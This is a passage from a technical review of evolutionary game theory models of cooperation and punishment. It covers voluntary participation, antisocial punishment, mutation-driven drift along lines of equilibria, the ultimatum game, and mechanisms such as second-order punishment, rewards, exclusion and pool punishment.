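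The option to stay out allows cooperation to return after defectors take over. In a population of defectors, each defector earns nothing while a nonparticipant earns 1, and a single nonparticipant has a 25% chance of taking over. Once most people stay out, groups are small and contributing benefits the contributor, as in the voluntary game without punishers, and a punisher has fewer defectors to fine. A single cooperator or punisher then has a 7% chance of taking over from the nonparticipants.

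Half of these recoveries lead straight to punishers. The other half lead to cooperators, after which the population usually repeats the cycle. Punishers dominate in the long run because their state is the hardest to leave. Each cooperator who appears has a 1% chance of ending it, compared with 7% to 25% for the newcomers that end the other states.

Voluntary participation therefore changes how long it takes to recover from a collapse, but it brings the punisher state no closer to being asymptotically stable. Cooperators replace punishers by drift with the same 1% probability in both games. Hauert and colleagues also let punishers fine people for staying out, which makes the punisher state harder to invade. But it also makes it harder for punishers to replace nonparticipants, and the share of time with punishers fell from 72% to 40%.

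The cost of punishing matters little because punishers and defectors are rarely present together. When Huhh recalculated the voluntary game with the cost halved from 0.3 to 0.15, the time the population spends as either punishers or cooperators rose only from 86% to about 87%. The fine and the income from staying out matter much more. Huhh finds that a fine of 0.15 undermines cooperation because defectors can then replace punishers directly. An income of 0.1 for staying out also undermines it, because the population then remains in defection for longer.

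Recovery also requires that players can choose not to take part. Hauert and colleagues give preserving the climate as an example of a public good from which nobody can withdraw.

### Antisocial punishment

With the four strategies in the voluntary game, only contributors can punish, and in the main version they punish only defectors. In experiments, some people who contribute little punish those who contribute more, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak objected in 2011 that cooperation collapses in the voluntary game when the model allows antisocial punishment.

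García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, tested the objection by simulating the game with three sets of strategies. Their standard case had a population of 100, groups of five, and a fine and a cost of punishing both equal to 1. They also varied the population and group sizes.

| Strategies | Who can punish whom | Cooperation in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | contributors punish defectors | high |
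| 9 | participants punish any participants; nonparticipants neither punish nor suffer punishment | as high as with 4 |
| 24 | everyone can punish anyone | collapses |

The largest set combines three actions (contribute, defect or stay out) with a separate choice of whether to punish each of the three, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies. The set of nine comes from *Leaving the loners alone* (García and Traulsen, 2012), an earlier reply to Rand and Nowak. That set includes defectors who punish contributors, and cooperation still survives when selection is strong. Antisocial punishment therefore undoes cooperation in this game only if it extends to people who stay out.

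Punishment can also block the return from defection to cooperation. Defectors who fine nonparticipants can stop them from taking over, and nonparticipants who fine contributors can stop cooperation from restarting. When everyone defects or nobody participates, these punishers have nobody to fine, so they earn the same as those around them who don't punish. They can therefore spread by drift, just as cooperators who don't punish can spread among those who do.

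Whether nonparticipants can punish depends on the situation. In García and Traulsen's example of a group hunt, someone who stays at home cannot see who contributed and cannot punish the hunters, but the hunters might well punish the person who stayed at home. The voluntary game's optimistic result holds only where people can withdraw without penalty.

The evidence on how people behave is also less clear than the objection implies. Wolff notes that experiments designed to separate antisocial punishment from retaliation show no sign of unprovoked attacks on cooperators, and that people who punish contributors are mostly retaliating or expecting to be punished themselves. But nobody had run such an experiment in the places where antisocial punishment is most common. If it is mostly retaliation, models should let people respond to earlier punishment, which the 24 fixed strategies don't allow.

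Punishment can also prevail in a compulsory game that includes antisocial punishers. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) simulates 10,000 individuals in groups of nine. Contributors can pay into a fund that punishes defectors, and defectors can pay into one that punishes contributors. Each fund also penalises those on its own side who don't pay into it. If both the public good and the funds multiply contributions enough, contributors who punish take over. If the funds are effective but the public good returns little, defectors who punish take over instead. If the funds spend too little on penalising those who don't pay, neither kind of punishment evolves.

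*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) finds that, with an unrestricted set of strategies, coordinated punishment can emerge from individual interactions, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits its stability.

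## Does steady mutation destroy neutrally stable cooperation or hold it in place?

Steady mutation can do either. Separate invasions by defectors always reduce the share of punishers, but steady mutation also brings in new punishers, who may make up for the loss. Whether they do depends on the size of the fine and on which strategies the mutants follow.

### The slow movement along the edge

Suppose that newcomers replace a share m of the population per unit of time, and that they are cooperators, defectors and punishers in fixed proportions tC, tD and tP, which add up to 1. In the punisher game, the shares then follow

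dx/dt = xy[(p + k)z − c] + m(tC − x)

dz/dt = zy[(p + k)z − c − k] + m(tP − z)

and defectors make up the rest.

*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) calls this additive mutation, because individuals change strategy at the same rate whatever they earn. In the multiplicative version, mutation happens at reproduction, so successful strategies produce more mutants. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019) derives the additive version from the multiplicative one by assuming that selection and mutation are both weak.

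When m is small, the share of defectors settles quickly, while the mix of cooperators and punishers changes slowly. The slow change can be derived in three steps.

1. Near the edge, selection removes defectors at the relative rate pz − c, and mutation brings them in at the rate m·tD. The two balance when y ≈ m·tD/(pz − c).
2. Insert this y into the equation for punishers. Since (p + k)z − c − k equals (pz − c) − k(1 − z), selection changes their share at the rate m·tD·z − m·tD·k·z(1 − z)/(pz − c).
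3. Add the mutation term m(tP − z) and use tC + tD + tP = 1.

The result is

dz/dt = m[tP(1 − z) − tC·z − tD·k·z(1 − z)/(pz − c)]

Each term has a simple meaning:

- **tP(1 − z)** is the gain from new punishers who take the place of cooperators.
- **tC·z** is the loss from new cooperators who take the place of punishers.
- **tD·k·z(1 − z)/(pz − c)** is the loss to cooperators while the population gets rid of new defectors. It is the same loss per defector as in a separate invasion.

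Because the rate m multiplies the whole expression, it determines how fast the population moves along the edge, but not its direction or where it stops. This holds only while defectors stay rare, which requires m to be small compared with pz − c, so the formula fails close to the punisher threshold.

### Two fines

Let the newcomers be a third of each type. The slow equation becomes

dz/dt = (m/3)[1 − 2z − k·z(1 − z)/(pz − c)]

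Mutation that adds new cooperators and new punishers would, by itself, bring the population to an even split between the two. The loss that defectors cause punishers lowers the punishers' share below half, and whether cooperation lasts depends on how far that share falls.

With the standard fine of 2.5, the bracket is negative whenever punishers exceed the 40% threshold. It is −0.46 at 70% punishers, −0.20 at 50% and −0.30 at 45%. No rest point remains on the cooperative side, so punishers decline until defectors can spread. If m is 0.001, a population with 70% punishers falls to the threshold after about 3,000 units of time. It would take about 7,200 if the same number of defectors arrived without other newcomers. Above 50% punishers, newcomers displace more punishers than cooperators, so the arrival of both in equal numbers speeds up the decline.

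Doubling the fine to 5 lowers the threshold to 20%. The bracket is zero when 9.8z² − 6.8z + 1 = 0, at 48.2% and 21.2% punishers. Punishers increase between these two values and decrease above the higher one. Any population that starts on the edge with more than about 21% punishers therefore ends with about 48%, and one that starts below that collapses.

The mix with 48% punishers is asymptotically stable. Its eigenvalues are about −1.41, for the disappearance of extra defectors, and −0.63m, for movement along the edge. The second eigenvalue is zero without mutation, and mutation makes it only slightly negative, so recovery along the edge is slow. With m = 0.001, a shift in the proportions of cooperators and punishers takes about 3,700 time units to shrink to a tenth of its size.

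Before mutation, both games pass the same test. A population with 48% punishers and no defectors is neutrally stable with either fine. Once mutation starts, cooperation persists at the higher fine and disappears at the lower one, however small m is. The condition for it to persist with equal numbers of newcomers is

p > 2c + k + 2√(ck)

which is 3.09 for the standard c and k. Neutrally stable cooperation only requires p > c. Between fines of 1 and 3.09, the punisher game has a whole interval of neutrally stable cooperative states, and an even inflow of the three strategies destroys all of them.

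### Which newcomers arrive

The proportions of each type among the newcomers matter as much as the fine. The table gives the share of punishers at which a cooperative population settles when m is very small, with the minimum starting share in brackets.

| Newcomers: cooperators / defectors / punishers | Fine of 2.5 | Fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100% / 0 | collapse | collapse |
| one third each | collapse | 48% (21%) |
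| 47.5% / 5% / 47.5% | 49% (41%) | 50% (20%) |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 64% (43%) | 66% (20%) |
| 0 / 50% / 50% | nearly 100% (43%) | nearly 100% (21%) |

The standard fine is enough to sustain cooperation if defectors are rare among the newcomers. If non-punishing cooperators and punishers arrive in equal numbers, defectors can make up at most about 11% of newcomers. They can make up a third if at least 40% of newcomers are punishers. If no non-punishing cooperators arrive, the population becomes almost all punishers, even if half the newcomers are defectors.

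Bauer and colleagues find the same dependence in a game between two populations, in which one side has two strategies that always earn the same. As mutation becomes rarer, the mix of those two strategies approaches their proportions among the newcomers, so different proportions lead to different points on the line of equilibria. If an equilibrium's Jacobian has no zero eigenvalue, there is a mutation equilibrium close to it for any proportions, provided that mutation is rare enough. The states on the cooperator–punisher edge have a zero eigenvalue, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

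By contrast, in rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses, an equal inflow of the three strategies turns the closed loops into inward spirals for every positive m. The inflow leaves the rest point where it was and subtracts m from the real part of each eigenvalue. Bauer and colleagues point out that when mutation is rare, the population approaches the rest point so slowly that a short series of observations would look like a permanent cycle.

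They also show that very strong mutation always produces one asymptotically stable state, which approaches the newcomers' proportions as the mutation rate rises. Asymptotic stability under strong mutation is therefore weak evidence that the game itself favours the state. In the punisher game with a fine of 5, the newcomers' proportions largely determine where the population settles, even when mutation is arbitrarily rare.

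*Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) studies a related game with punishers and mutation and finds a stable mix near the cooperator–punisher edge, with more cooperators than punishers. The slow equation gives this result whenever mutation produces cooperators and punishers in equal numbers, because the loss caused by defectors always pushes the punishers' share below half.

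The same paper finds that a finite population with a low mutation rate is more likely to consist entirely of punishers than entirely of cooperators. The slow equation doesn't predict this. It describes a finite population only if enough newcomers arrive to outweigh random drift along the edge.

### Mutation in a village commons

In an appendix, Sethi and Somanathan test whether their cooperative villagers survive steady mutation. They use the example with ten users in which each sanction costs a defector 0.8 and an enforcer 0.1. A third of the newcomers follow each strategy. With m for the rate and s for the share that follows a strategy, their equation is

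ds/dt = (1 − m)s(f − f̄) + m(t − s)

where f is the strategy's payoff and t is its share of the newcomers. They calculate the equilibria for ten values of m, from 0.005 to 0.05.

| Shares of cooperators / defectors / enforcers | m = 0.005 | m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative equilibrium | 56.3% / 0.1% / 43.6% | 55.7% / 0.9% / 43.4% |
| Defector equilibrium | 0.9% / 98.9% / 0.1% | 9.7% / 88.7% / 1.6% |

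A tenfold increase in mutation hardly changes the mix of cooperators and enforcers, because m does not affect where the slow equation stops. With this example's values, c = 1.56, p = 8 and k = 1, the equation gives 43.6% enforcers and 56.4% cooperators, in agreement with the appendix. It also gives a tipping point at about 24% enforcers, above the 20% threshold for neutral stability.

Sethi and Somanathan report that both kinds of equilibrium are asymptotically stable at every mutation rate they try. This conclusion is correct, but some of their printed eigenvalues are wrong. At m = 0.005, the large eigenvalue of the cooperative equilibrium is −1.92, as printed, but the small one is about −0.0026, not −0.006. A shift along the edge therefore takes about 900 units of time to shrink to a tenth of its size, rather than the 380 that the printed value would give.

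At the same mutation rate, the eigenvalues at the defector equilibrium are real, about −0.18 and −1.15. The paper instead prints the complex pair −0.704 ± 0.739i, which would mean that nearby paths spiral. The formulas in its proof of Proposition 2 give −0.18 and −1.18 without mutation, and a mutation rate this small cannot turn two widely separated real eigenvalues into a complex pair.

The example is also fairly close to the limit. By the condition above, cooperation persists with equal numbers of newcomers only if each sanction reduces a defector's payoff by more than about 0.66. If sanctions were half as strong as in the example, states with more than 39% enforcers would still be neutrally stable, but steady mutation would destroy cooperation.

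Sethi and Somanathan concede in a footnote that the cooperative outcome is no longer stable if only defectors arrive. Without new enforcers, the slow equation contains only the loss caused by defectors, so enforcers decline whatever the mix. When all three strategies arrive, they claim the outcome is robust for a range of parameters, and they explain that mutation must then favour enforcers over cooperators by enough to offset selection. It does in the example, because enforcers make up half of the non-defecting newcomers but only 44% of the non-defecting residents.

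They are less convincing about chance. Citing work by Glenn Ellison, they argue that random shocks will very rarely move the population from one equilibrium to another, because payoffs depend on the whole community. This argument works for an equilibrium where selection reverses small deviations in every direction. Along the edge, only the slow inflow of newcomers opposes random drift. Sethi and Somanathan say a local commons usually has a few tens to a few hundred people. With 100 people who replace each other as in the Moran process, one generation of drift typically moves the share of enforcers by about 7 percentage points, and the tipping point is only 20 points away.

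### Refusing low offers in the ultimatum game

A closely related problem arises in the ultimatum game, a bargaining game in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. This outcome is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is best even in situations that never arise in play. In the first experiment on the game, the most common offer was half the money.

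Refusing a low offer is a form of costly punishment, because the responder gives up money to deprive the proposer of more. When nobody makes low offers, responders who would refuse them earn the same as those who would accept. So this game also has lines of equilibria, and selection doesn't determine how many responders would refuse.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, add mutation to a version with a sum of 40. Proposers offer a whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum acceptable offer in the same range. Proposers and responders are separate populations that each follow the same equation as Sethi and Somanathan's villagers, with rate m₁ for proposers and m₂ for responders. Gale and colleagues call this inflow "noise" and attribute it to people who mistake the game for another one. All 40 strategies are equally common at the start and among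 the newcomers. The table shows the most common offer once the shares have stopped changing in their first 15 decimal places.

| | m₂ = 0.1 | m₂ = 0.01 | m₂ = 0.001 | m₂ = 0.0001 | m₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ = 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| m₁ = 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| m₁ = 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| m₁ = 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| m₁ = 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When responders are noisier than proposers, the usual offer is 9, a little more than a fifth of the sum. When proposers are at least a hundred times noisier, it is 1, the subgame-perfect offer. Along each diagonal, where the ratio of the two noise rates is constant, the offers are almost the same, although the rates themselves differ by factors of up to 1,000. So the ratio matters even when both rates are tiny.

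A smaller game shows the mechanism. Proposers make either a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low offer. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if not. Let a be the share of responders who would accept a low offer. High offers pay better as long as a is below two thirds. Half of the newcomers on each side follow each strategy. If nearly all proposers make high offers, the same three steps as in the punisher game give

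da/dt = m₂(1/2 − a) + m₁·a(1 − a)/[2(2 − 3a)]

New responders push a, the share of responders who accept low offers, towards one half. New proposers who make low offers push it up, because responders who refuse those offers lose money. Gale and colleagues show that the two effects can balance only if the ratio of the responders' mutation rate to the proposers', m₂/m₁, is above 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If the ratio is ten and a starts below 64%, it settles at about 53%. The other responders still refuse low offers, and proposers keep making high ones.

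The required ratio depends on the game. In the version with 40 possible offers, equal noise on both sides is enough to sustain an offer of 7. But if a proposer earned 5 instead of 3 from an accepted low offer, no ratio would be high enough, because a low offer would earn more against an even mix of responders. The same happens in the punisher game with a fine below 2 and equal numbers of newcomers, because the threshold is then above 50% and the inflow pushes the population below it.

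Gale and colleagues argue that responders are likely to be noisier because people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and a responder offered 1 loses almost nothing by refusing it. When they let noise fall as the difference between the best and worst payoffs rises, the usual offer was 9 in all 16 parameter combinations they tried.

A similar argument favours punishers. Near the cooperator–punisher edge, choosing wrongly between punishing and not punishing barely lowers a player's payoff, whereas defecting lowers it by pz − c. If players make mistakes less often when they lose more by them, few newcomers will be defectors, and even the standard fine can sustain cooperation if defectors make up less than about 11% of newcomers. But the inflow would then depend on payoffs, and the argument gives no reason to expect as many new punishers as new cooperators. If 95% of newcomers were cooperators,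 5% were defectors and none were punishers, punishers would die out with either fine.

Stopping the calculations early can also mislead. When Gale and colleagues stopped as soon as the first five decimal places were steady, the usual offer was 7 or 9 in every case. With m₁ = 0.01 and m₂ = 0.0001, for example, offers first settled at 9 and only much later fell to 1. Gale and colleagues caution against reading much into the figure of 20%, because other assumptions about which mistakes responders make lead to higher or lower offers.

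### Where the disturbances have to point

Gale and colleagues conclude that a population can stay on a stretch of a line of rest points if disturbances keep pushing it back into the states from which selection leads to that stretch. In the punisher game with a fine of 5, the stretch from just above 21% punishers upwards meets this condition. With a fine of 2.5 and equal numbers of newcomers, no stretch meets it, because disturbances push the population towards the threshold from every point above it.

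Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, turn this into a general theory of connected sets of equilibria. They give a sufficient condition for disturbances, which they call drift, to create states with strong stability properties near such a set. So if the stability of such a set depends on drift, we cannot use a model without drift to determine which equilibria will last.

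Caminati, Innocenti and Ricciuti (2008), in *Drift and equilibrium selection with human and computer players*, tested the theory in a laboratory using two versions of a game. The first player can exit and receive 7, or continue by choosing Red or Black while the second player chooses Left or Right. Red earns the first player 9 against Left in both versions, but it earns 0 against Right in game A and 7 in game B. Exiting is therefore the best choice in game A as long as no more than 78% of second players choose Left, but in game B only if none of them do. Drift that makes second players choose both options should leave exiting stable in game A and undermine it in game B.

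For the first 25 of 60 rounds, the participants played against computers, which steered some of them towards exiting. The participants then played against each other. Among first players who had been steered towards exiting, the share who exited fell from 96% in round 25 to 71% in round 60 in game A, and from 84% to 3% in game B.

The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is not strong evidence for drift. In game B, choosing Red never earns a player less than exiting and sometimes earns more, so a careful player would choose it without any learning or noise. The fall from 96% to 71% in game A also doesn't show whether exiting would have lasted. Caminati and colleagues report a significant difference between second players steered in different directions in game A, but their test statistic of 1.08 is below the critical value they cite, so it doesn't support that claim.

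Uriarte (2003), in *A Model of Evolutionary Drift*, objects that Binmore and Samuelson give little insight into which disturbances to expect. Uriarte proposes that some people judge how well they are doing by how many others follow the same strategy. They tend to keep a common strategy, and if they are dissatisfied, they try any of the others with equal probability. With suitable parameters, this drift can stabilise an equilibrium however small the set it belongs to, whereas in Binmore and Samuelson's model the size of the set matters. Uriarte's model also produces ultimatum game offers consistent with experiments, unlike Gale and colleagues' version.

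The outcome also depends on how people learn. Gale and colleagues expect their results to hold whenever strategies grow at rates that rise smoothly with their payoff advantage. *The Best Experienced Payoff Dynamic in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Lahkar and Mahanta, 2025) studies people who instead try each strategy a few times and adopt the one with the best average result. A high offer is half of the sum being divided, and a low offer is 1. If people try each strategy twice and the sum is above 4, the population almost always ends with 53% high offers and 69% of responders willing to accept low ones. With three trials and a sum above 6, a state with 21% high offers and a state with only low offers are both stable.

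Neither of these mixed states is a Nash equilibrium, and the line of equilibria plays no part in the analysis. The main reason is that Lahkar and Mahanta assume a responder accepts when accepting and refusing have earned the same payoff. So if every offer is high, all responders who reconsider become willing to accept low offers, and the population leaves the line even without mutation. The same rule in the punisher game, with ties broken in favour of not punishing, would remove punishers as soon as defectors had gone.

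## Which changes to the game make cooperation asymptotically stable?

The simplest way to make cooperation in the punisher game asymptotically stable is to let punishers earn slightly more than other cooperators even when nobody defects. Fines must still be large enough to keep defectors from invading. Most proposed remedies try to create this advantage, either by rewarding punishers or by penalising cooperators who leave the punishing to others. Some leave the payoffs of punishers and other cooperators equal when nobody defects, and change only the direction in which rare defectors push the population along the cooperator–punisher edge.

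### A small cost or a small bonus

Suppose each punisher pays a fixed cost q, perhaps for keeping watch, whether or not anyone defects. The punishers' payoff becomes

f_P = b(1 − y) − c − ky − q

When everyone is a punisher, the eigenvalues are the growth rates of rare cooperators, q, and rare defectors, c + q − p. With q = 0.01 and the standard values, these are 0.01 and −1.49. Defectors die out, but cooperators spread whenever q is positive, which makes the all-punisher state unstable. Cooney finds the same when punishers have only a fixed cost.

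On the cooperator–punisher edge, the ratio of cooperators to punishers now grows at rate q, and only the two corners remain rest points. Even without defectors, the punishers' share falls from 99% to the 40% threshold in about 500 units of time. Defectors that arrive after that can spread.

If each punisher receives a bonus g, the eigenvalues at the all-punisher state become −g and c − g − p, so any positive bonus makes that state asymptotically stable when the fine p exceeds c. A bonus of 0.01 is enough even if punishing a defector lowers the punisher's payoff by k = 0.2, because the all-punisher state has no defectors to punish. Punishers earn more than cooperators as long as defectors make up less than g/k of the population, which is 5% here.

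With this bonus, a small shift along the edge takes 230 units of time to shrink to a tenth of its original size. That is slow, but small invasions shift the population very little. At 70% punishers, an invasion of 1% defectors lowers the logarithm of the ratio of punishers to cooperators by 0.0027, and the bonus makes up for this in about 0.3 units of time.

More generally, let d(z) be the punishers' payoff minus the cooperators' when nobody defects. On the edge,

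dz/dt = z(1 − z)d(z)

In the punisher game d is zero everywhere, but almost any other function is zero only at a few points. Almost any small change in payoffs therefore replaces the line of rest points with a few isolated ones. At a mix z₀ of the two strategies where d(z₀) = 0, the eigenvalues are z₀(1 − z₀)d′(z₀) and c − pz₀. The mix is asymptotically stable if d is decreasing at z₀ and z₀ is above the punisher threshold.

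For example, suppose that each punisher pays 0.02 to keep watch, and everyone pays 0.01 into a fund that the punishers divide. Then d(z) = 0.01/z − 0.02. The share of punishers grows when it is below 50%, because each punisher then receives more than 0.02 from the fund, and it shrinks when it is above 50%. The even mix has eigenvalues −0.01 and −0.25, so it is asymptotically stable.

The line of rest points is therefore structurally unstable, because it persists only under changes that keep the payoffs of cooperators and punishers equal when nobody defects, such as a change in the fine. But it remains a good approximation for a limited time. With q = 0.01, a small group of defectors still disappears within a few units of time, while the mix of cooperators and punishers takes hundreds of units to change much.

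A private benefit from punishing may not be enough to protect cooperation. Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that in Boyd and Richerson's 1992 work on punishment in large groups, if the private benefit exceeds the cost, punishers may increase at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency. In the punisher game, punishers would have to exceed 40% to keep defectors out.

### Punishing those who do not punish

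A common proposal is to punish second-order free riders as well. Suppose that each punisher fines each non-punishing cooperator f, at a cost of h, whether or not anyone has defected. (Without a subscript, f is this fine rather than a payoff.) When there are no defectors, a cooperator loses fz and a punisher loses h(1 − z), so

d(z) = (f + h)z − h

Punishers earn more than cooperators when their share of the population, z, is above h/(f + h). Above this threshold the population moves to all punishers, and below it to all cooperators. The all-punisher state has eigenvalues −f and c − p, so it is asymptotically stable when the fine for defectors, p, is greater than c.

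With f = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the tipping point is 17%. If f and h are both 0.2, it is 50%, and a population with 45% punishers, which was neutrally stable without second-order punishment, loses all its punishers. Second-order punishment makes one cooperative state asymptotically stable, but the mixed states on the edge no longer last.

The calculation assumes that punishers can recognise second-order free riders when there is nobody to punish. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, point out that they can't if punishment only takes place after someone has defected. Suppose instead that punishers can fine a cooperator only for failing to punish an actual defector. The second-order fines and their costs are then proportional to y, and near the edge

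f_P − f_C ≈ y[(f + h)z − h − k]

This is zero when there are no defectors, so the line of rest points remains. But with f = 0.5, h = 0.1 and k = 0.2, the bracket is positive when the share of punishers is above 50%, so each failed invasion now increases that share. Axelrod's second norms game works in a similar way.

Random drift can still remove the punishers while nobody defects, as Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024) also note in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*. In one version of the model by Sigmund and colleagues, new strategies appear so rarely that the population never contains more than two at once. Punishers, non-punishers and defectors are therefore never all present at once, so second-order fines have no effect on the long-run outcome.

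Even if punishers can always recognise non-punishers, the neutrality returns when the game includes lenient punishers, who punish defectors but not cooperators who fail to punish. In a population of strict punishers, who punish both, a lenient punisher earns the same as everyone else, so there is again a zero eigenvalue. Whenever a share x of non-punishing cooperators enters, fining them reduces a strict punisher's payoff by hx, while lenient punishers lose nothing. Repeated entries of cooperators therefore replace strict punishers with lenient ones, just as repeated entries of defectors replace punishers with cooperators in the original game. Once no strict punishers remain, the game is the same as the original.

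Fining lenient punishers would only move the problem up another level. Boyd and Richerson's moralistic strategy instead applies one rule at every level. Moralists punish defectors, people who do not punish defectors, people who do not punish those non-punishers, and so on. A lenient punisher breaks the rule by ignoring a non-punisher, so no one can safely skip punishing at any level. They also show that such strategies can stabilise any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group.

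The rule works only if there are defections to punish. If everyone always cooperates, someone who would never punish never breaks the rule. Mistakes can provide these defections. Suppose people who mean to cooperate defect by mistake in a fraction e of meetings, and anyone who fails to punish a mistake loses f in total. Among moralists, non-punishing cooperators then grow at the rate e(k − f). With e = 1%, k = 0.2 and f = 0.5, this rate is −0.003, so the non-punishers disappear, but they take about 770 units of time to fall to a tenth of their initial share. Without the second-order fine, their growth rate would be ek = 0.002. Mistakes would then act like a fixed cost of punishing, and the all-punisher state would be unstable.

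Lenient punishers are eliminated too only if people sometimes mistakenly fail to punish. Without these mistakes, nobody would have a reason to punish a non-punisher, so strict and lenient punishers would earn the same.

### Rewards as well as fines

People can reward cooperation even when everyone cooperates, so those who fail to give rewards are still visible. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2015) compares 24 combinations of rewards and punishments. In its game, a donor may help a recipient, a third person may reward or punish the donor, and a fourth may reward or punish the third. The strategies are to defect, to cooperate without providing incentives, and to cooperate and provide them.

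| Incentives in the system | Number of systems | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for defectors, no rewards for cooperators | 4 | at best a line of rest points, as in the punisher game |
| Rewards for cooperators, no incentives to give them | 5 | always collapses |
| Rewards for cooperators, and incentives to give them | 15 | asymptotically stable if incentives are effective enough |

The first row includes systems that punish non-punishers or reward punishers, because both incentives disappear when there is nobody to punish. In the second row, rewards act like a fixed cost, since providers give them while other cooperators receive them without giving any.

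For the third row, let μ be the gain or loss that an incentive causes per unit of its cost. If a first-level incentive costs a fraction δ of the cost of helping, and a second-level incentive the same fraction of a first-level one, the conditions for asymptotic stability are:

| Incentive to give rewards | Condition | With δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| rewards for those who reward | μ > 1 + 1/δ | μ > 3 |
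| fines for those who do not reward | μ > 1/δ | μ > 2 |
| both | μ > (1 + δ)/(2δ) | μ > 1.5 |

In every case, an incentive has to be worth more than it costs. This is plausible for a fine, but Okada and colleagues themselves ask whether it is plausible for a reward.

Okada and colleagues conclude that these systems completely resolve the second-order free-rider problem without third-level incentives. This conclusion depends on the assumption that anyone who provides first-level incentives also provides second-level ones. They acknowledge that third-order free riders, who would provide only first-level incentives, would destabilise cooperation again. They cite experiments by Kiyonari and Barclay that give the assumption some support. In these experiments, people readily rewarded those who had rewarded cooperators but did not punish non-punishers.

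### Excluding defectors

Exclusion changes the effect of rare defectors but leaves the line of rest points in place. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, excluders contribute to a public good and lose γ in payoff for each defector they bar from sharing it. The remaining members divide the barred defectors' shares, so exclusion can benefit the excluder.

Take groups of five with a multiplier of 3, a contribution of 1 and γ = 0.03. Each defector who stays in the group takes 0.6 from every other member's return. If z is now the share of excluders, the payoff difference between excluders and cooperators is

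f_E − f_C = 4y[0.6(1 − z)³ − 0.03]

Here (1 − z)³ is the chance that none of the other three members would exclude a given defector. When excluders are rare, excluding a defector usually prevents a payoff loss of 0.6 and lowers the excluder's payoff by 0.03. When excluders are common, another member would probably have excluded the defector anyway. The expected gain from excluding a defector equals the 0.03 loss at 63% excluders.

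Without defectors, excluders and other cooperators earn the same payoff, so every mix of the two is a rest point. Rare defectors can't invade if at least 4.5% of the population are excluders. Above that threshold, an invasion of defectors raises the share of excluders if that share is below 63% and lowers it if it is above. A steady inflow of only defectors therefore holds this population near 63% excluders, whereas it always destroys cooperation in the punisher game.

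Exclusion also allows cooperation to start from full defection. A lone excluder among defectors bars the other four and earns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, while the defectors earn nothing. Both results require that detecting defectors takes little from an excluder's payoff. Sasaki and Uchida acknowledge that if monitoring lowers excluders' payoffs, cooperators do better than excluders and full cooperation is no longer stable. They suggest that group members can share the burden by rotation, as when they take turns hosting a potluck party.

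### Paying for punishment in advance

In pool punishment, people pay into a fund for punishing defectors before they know whether anyone will defect. The fee is a fixed cost, so by itself it makes cooperation less stable. But it also lets people see who hasn't paid, even if everyone contributes to the public good, so they can use the fund to fine these second-order free riders without waiting for someone to defect.

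Sigmund and colleagues use groups of five with a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 1, and divide each contribution among the other four members. Pool punishers pay a fee of 0.7, and each one in the group adds 0.7 to the fine. In a large population where everyone has to take part and all are pool punishers, newcomers have these growth rates under the replicator dynamics:

| Newcomer | Fines only for defectors | Fines also for those who do not pay the fee |
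|---|---|---|
| Cooperator who does not pay | +0.7 | −2.1 |
| Defector | −1.1 | −1.1 |

With second-order fines, both eigenvalues are negative, so the state is asymptotically stable. But Sigmund and colleagues write that "Efficiency is traded for stability." Everyone earns 1.3, compared with 2 in a population made up entirely of peer punishers, who pay nothing when nobody defects.

One fee pays for both kinds of fine, so nobody can support fines for defectors without also supporting fines for people who don't pay the fee. The problem of lenient punishers therefore doesn't arise. This is a property of the institution, and Sigmund and colleagues leave open how people would set it up and who would control it.

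They also simulate finite populations in which people can decline to take part. In the limit of very rare mutation and strong imitation, the population consists of pool punishers one seventh of the time if the fund fines only defectors, and all the time if it also fines people who do not pay into it (second-order fines). When peer punishers compete with pool punishers in a population of 100, peer punishers prevail about 95% of the time without second-order fines, but pool punishers always prevail when such fines are used.

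If everyone has to take part, defectors take over in the long run. The cooperative state is asymptotically stable, but so is all-defect. In a population of only pool punishers and defectors, the punishers earn more only when they make up more than about 61% of it. Below that share, the population moves toward all-defect instead of the cooperative state.

The fines in this model grow with the number of people who pay, but stability does not require that. Ishikawa and Fontanari use fixed fines and let the payers share the cost of the institution, which exists only if enough people pay. A population in which everyone pays is stable if the cost per person is below the fine for not paying, and if this cost plus the contribution is below the fine for defecting.

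Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) likewise find in *Sanctions as honest signals* that pool punishment is stable only if it includes second-order punishment or if investment in the institution also serves as a signal. People seem willing to accept the cost of second-order punishment. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, by Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), most participants chose pool punishment over peer punishment when the pool also punished second-order free riders.

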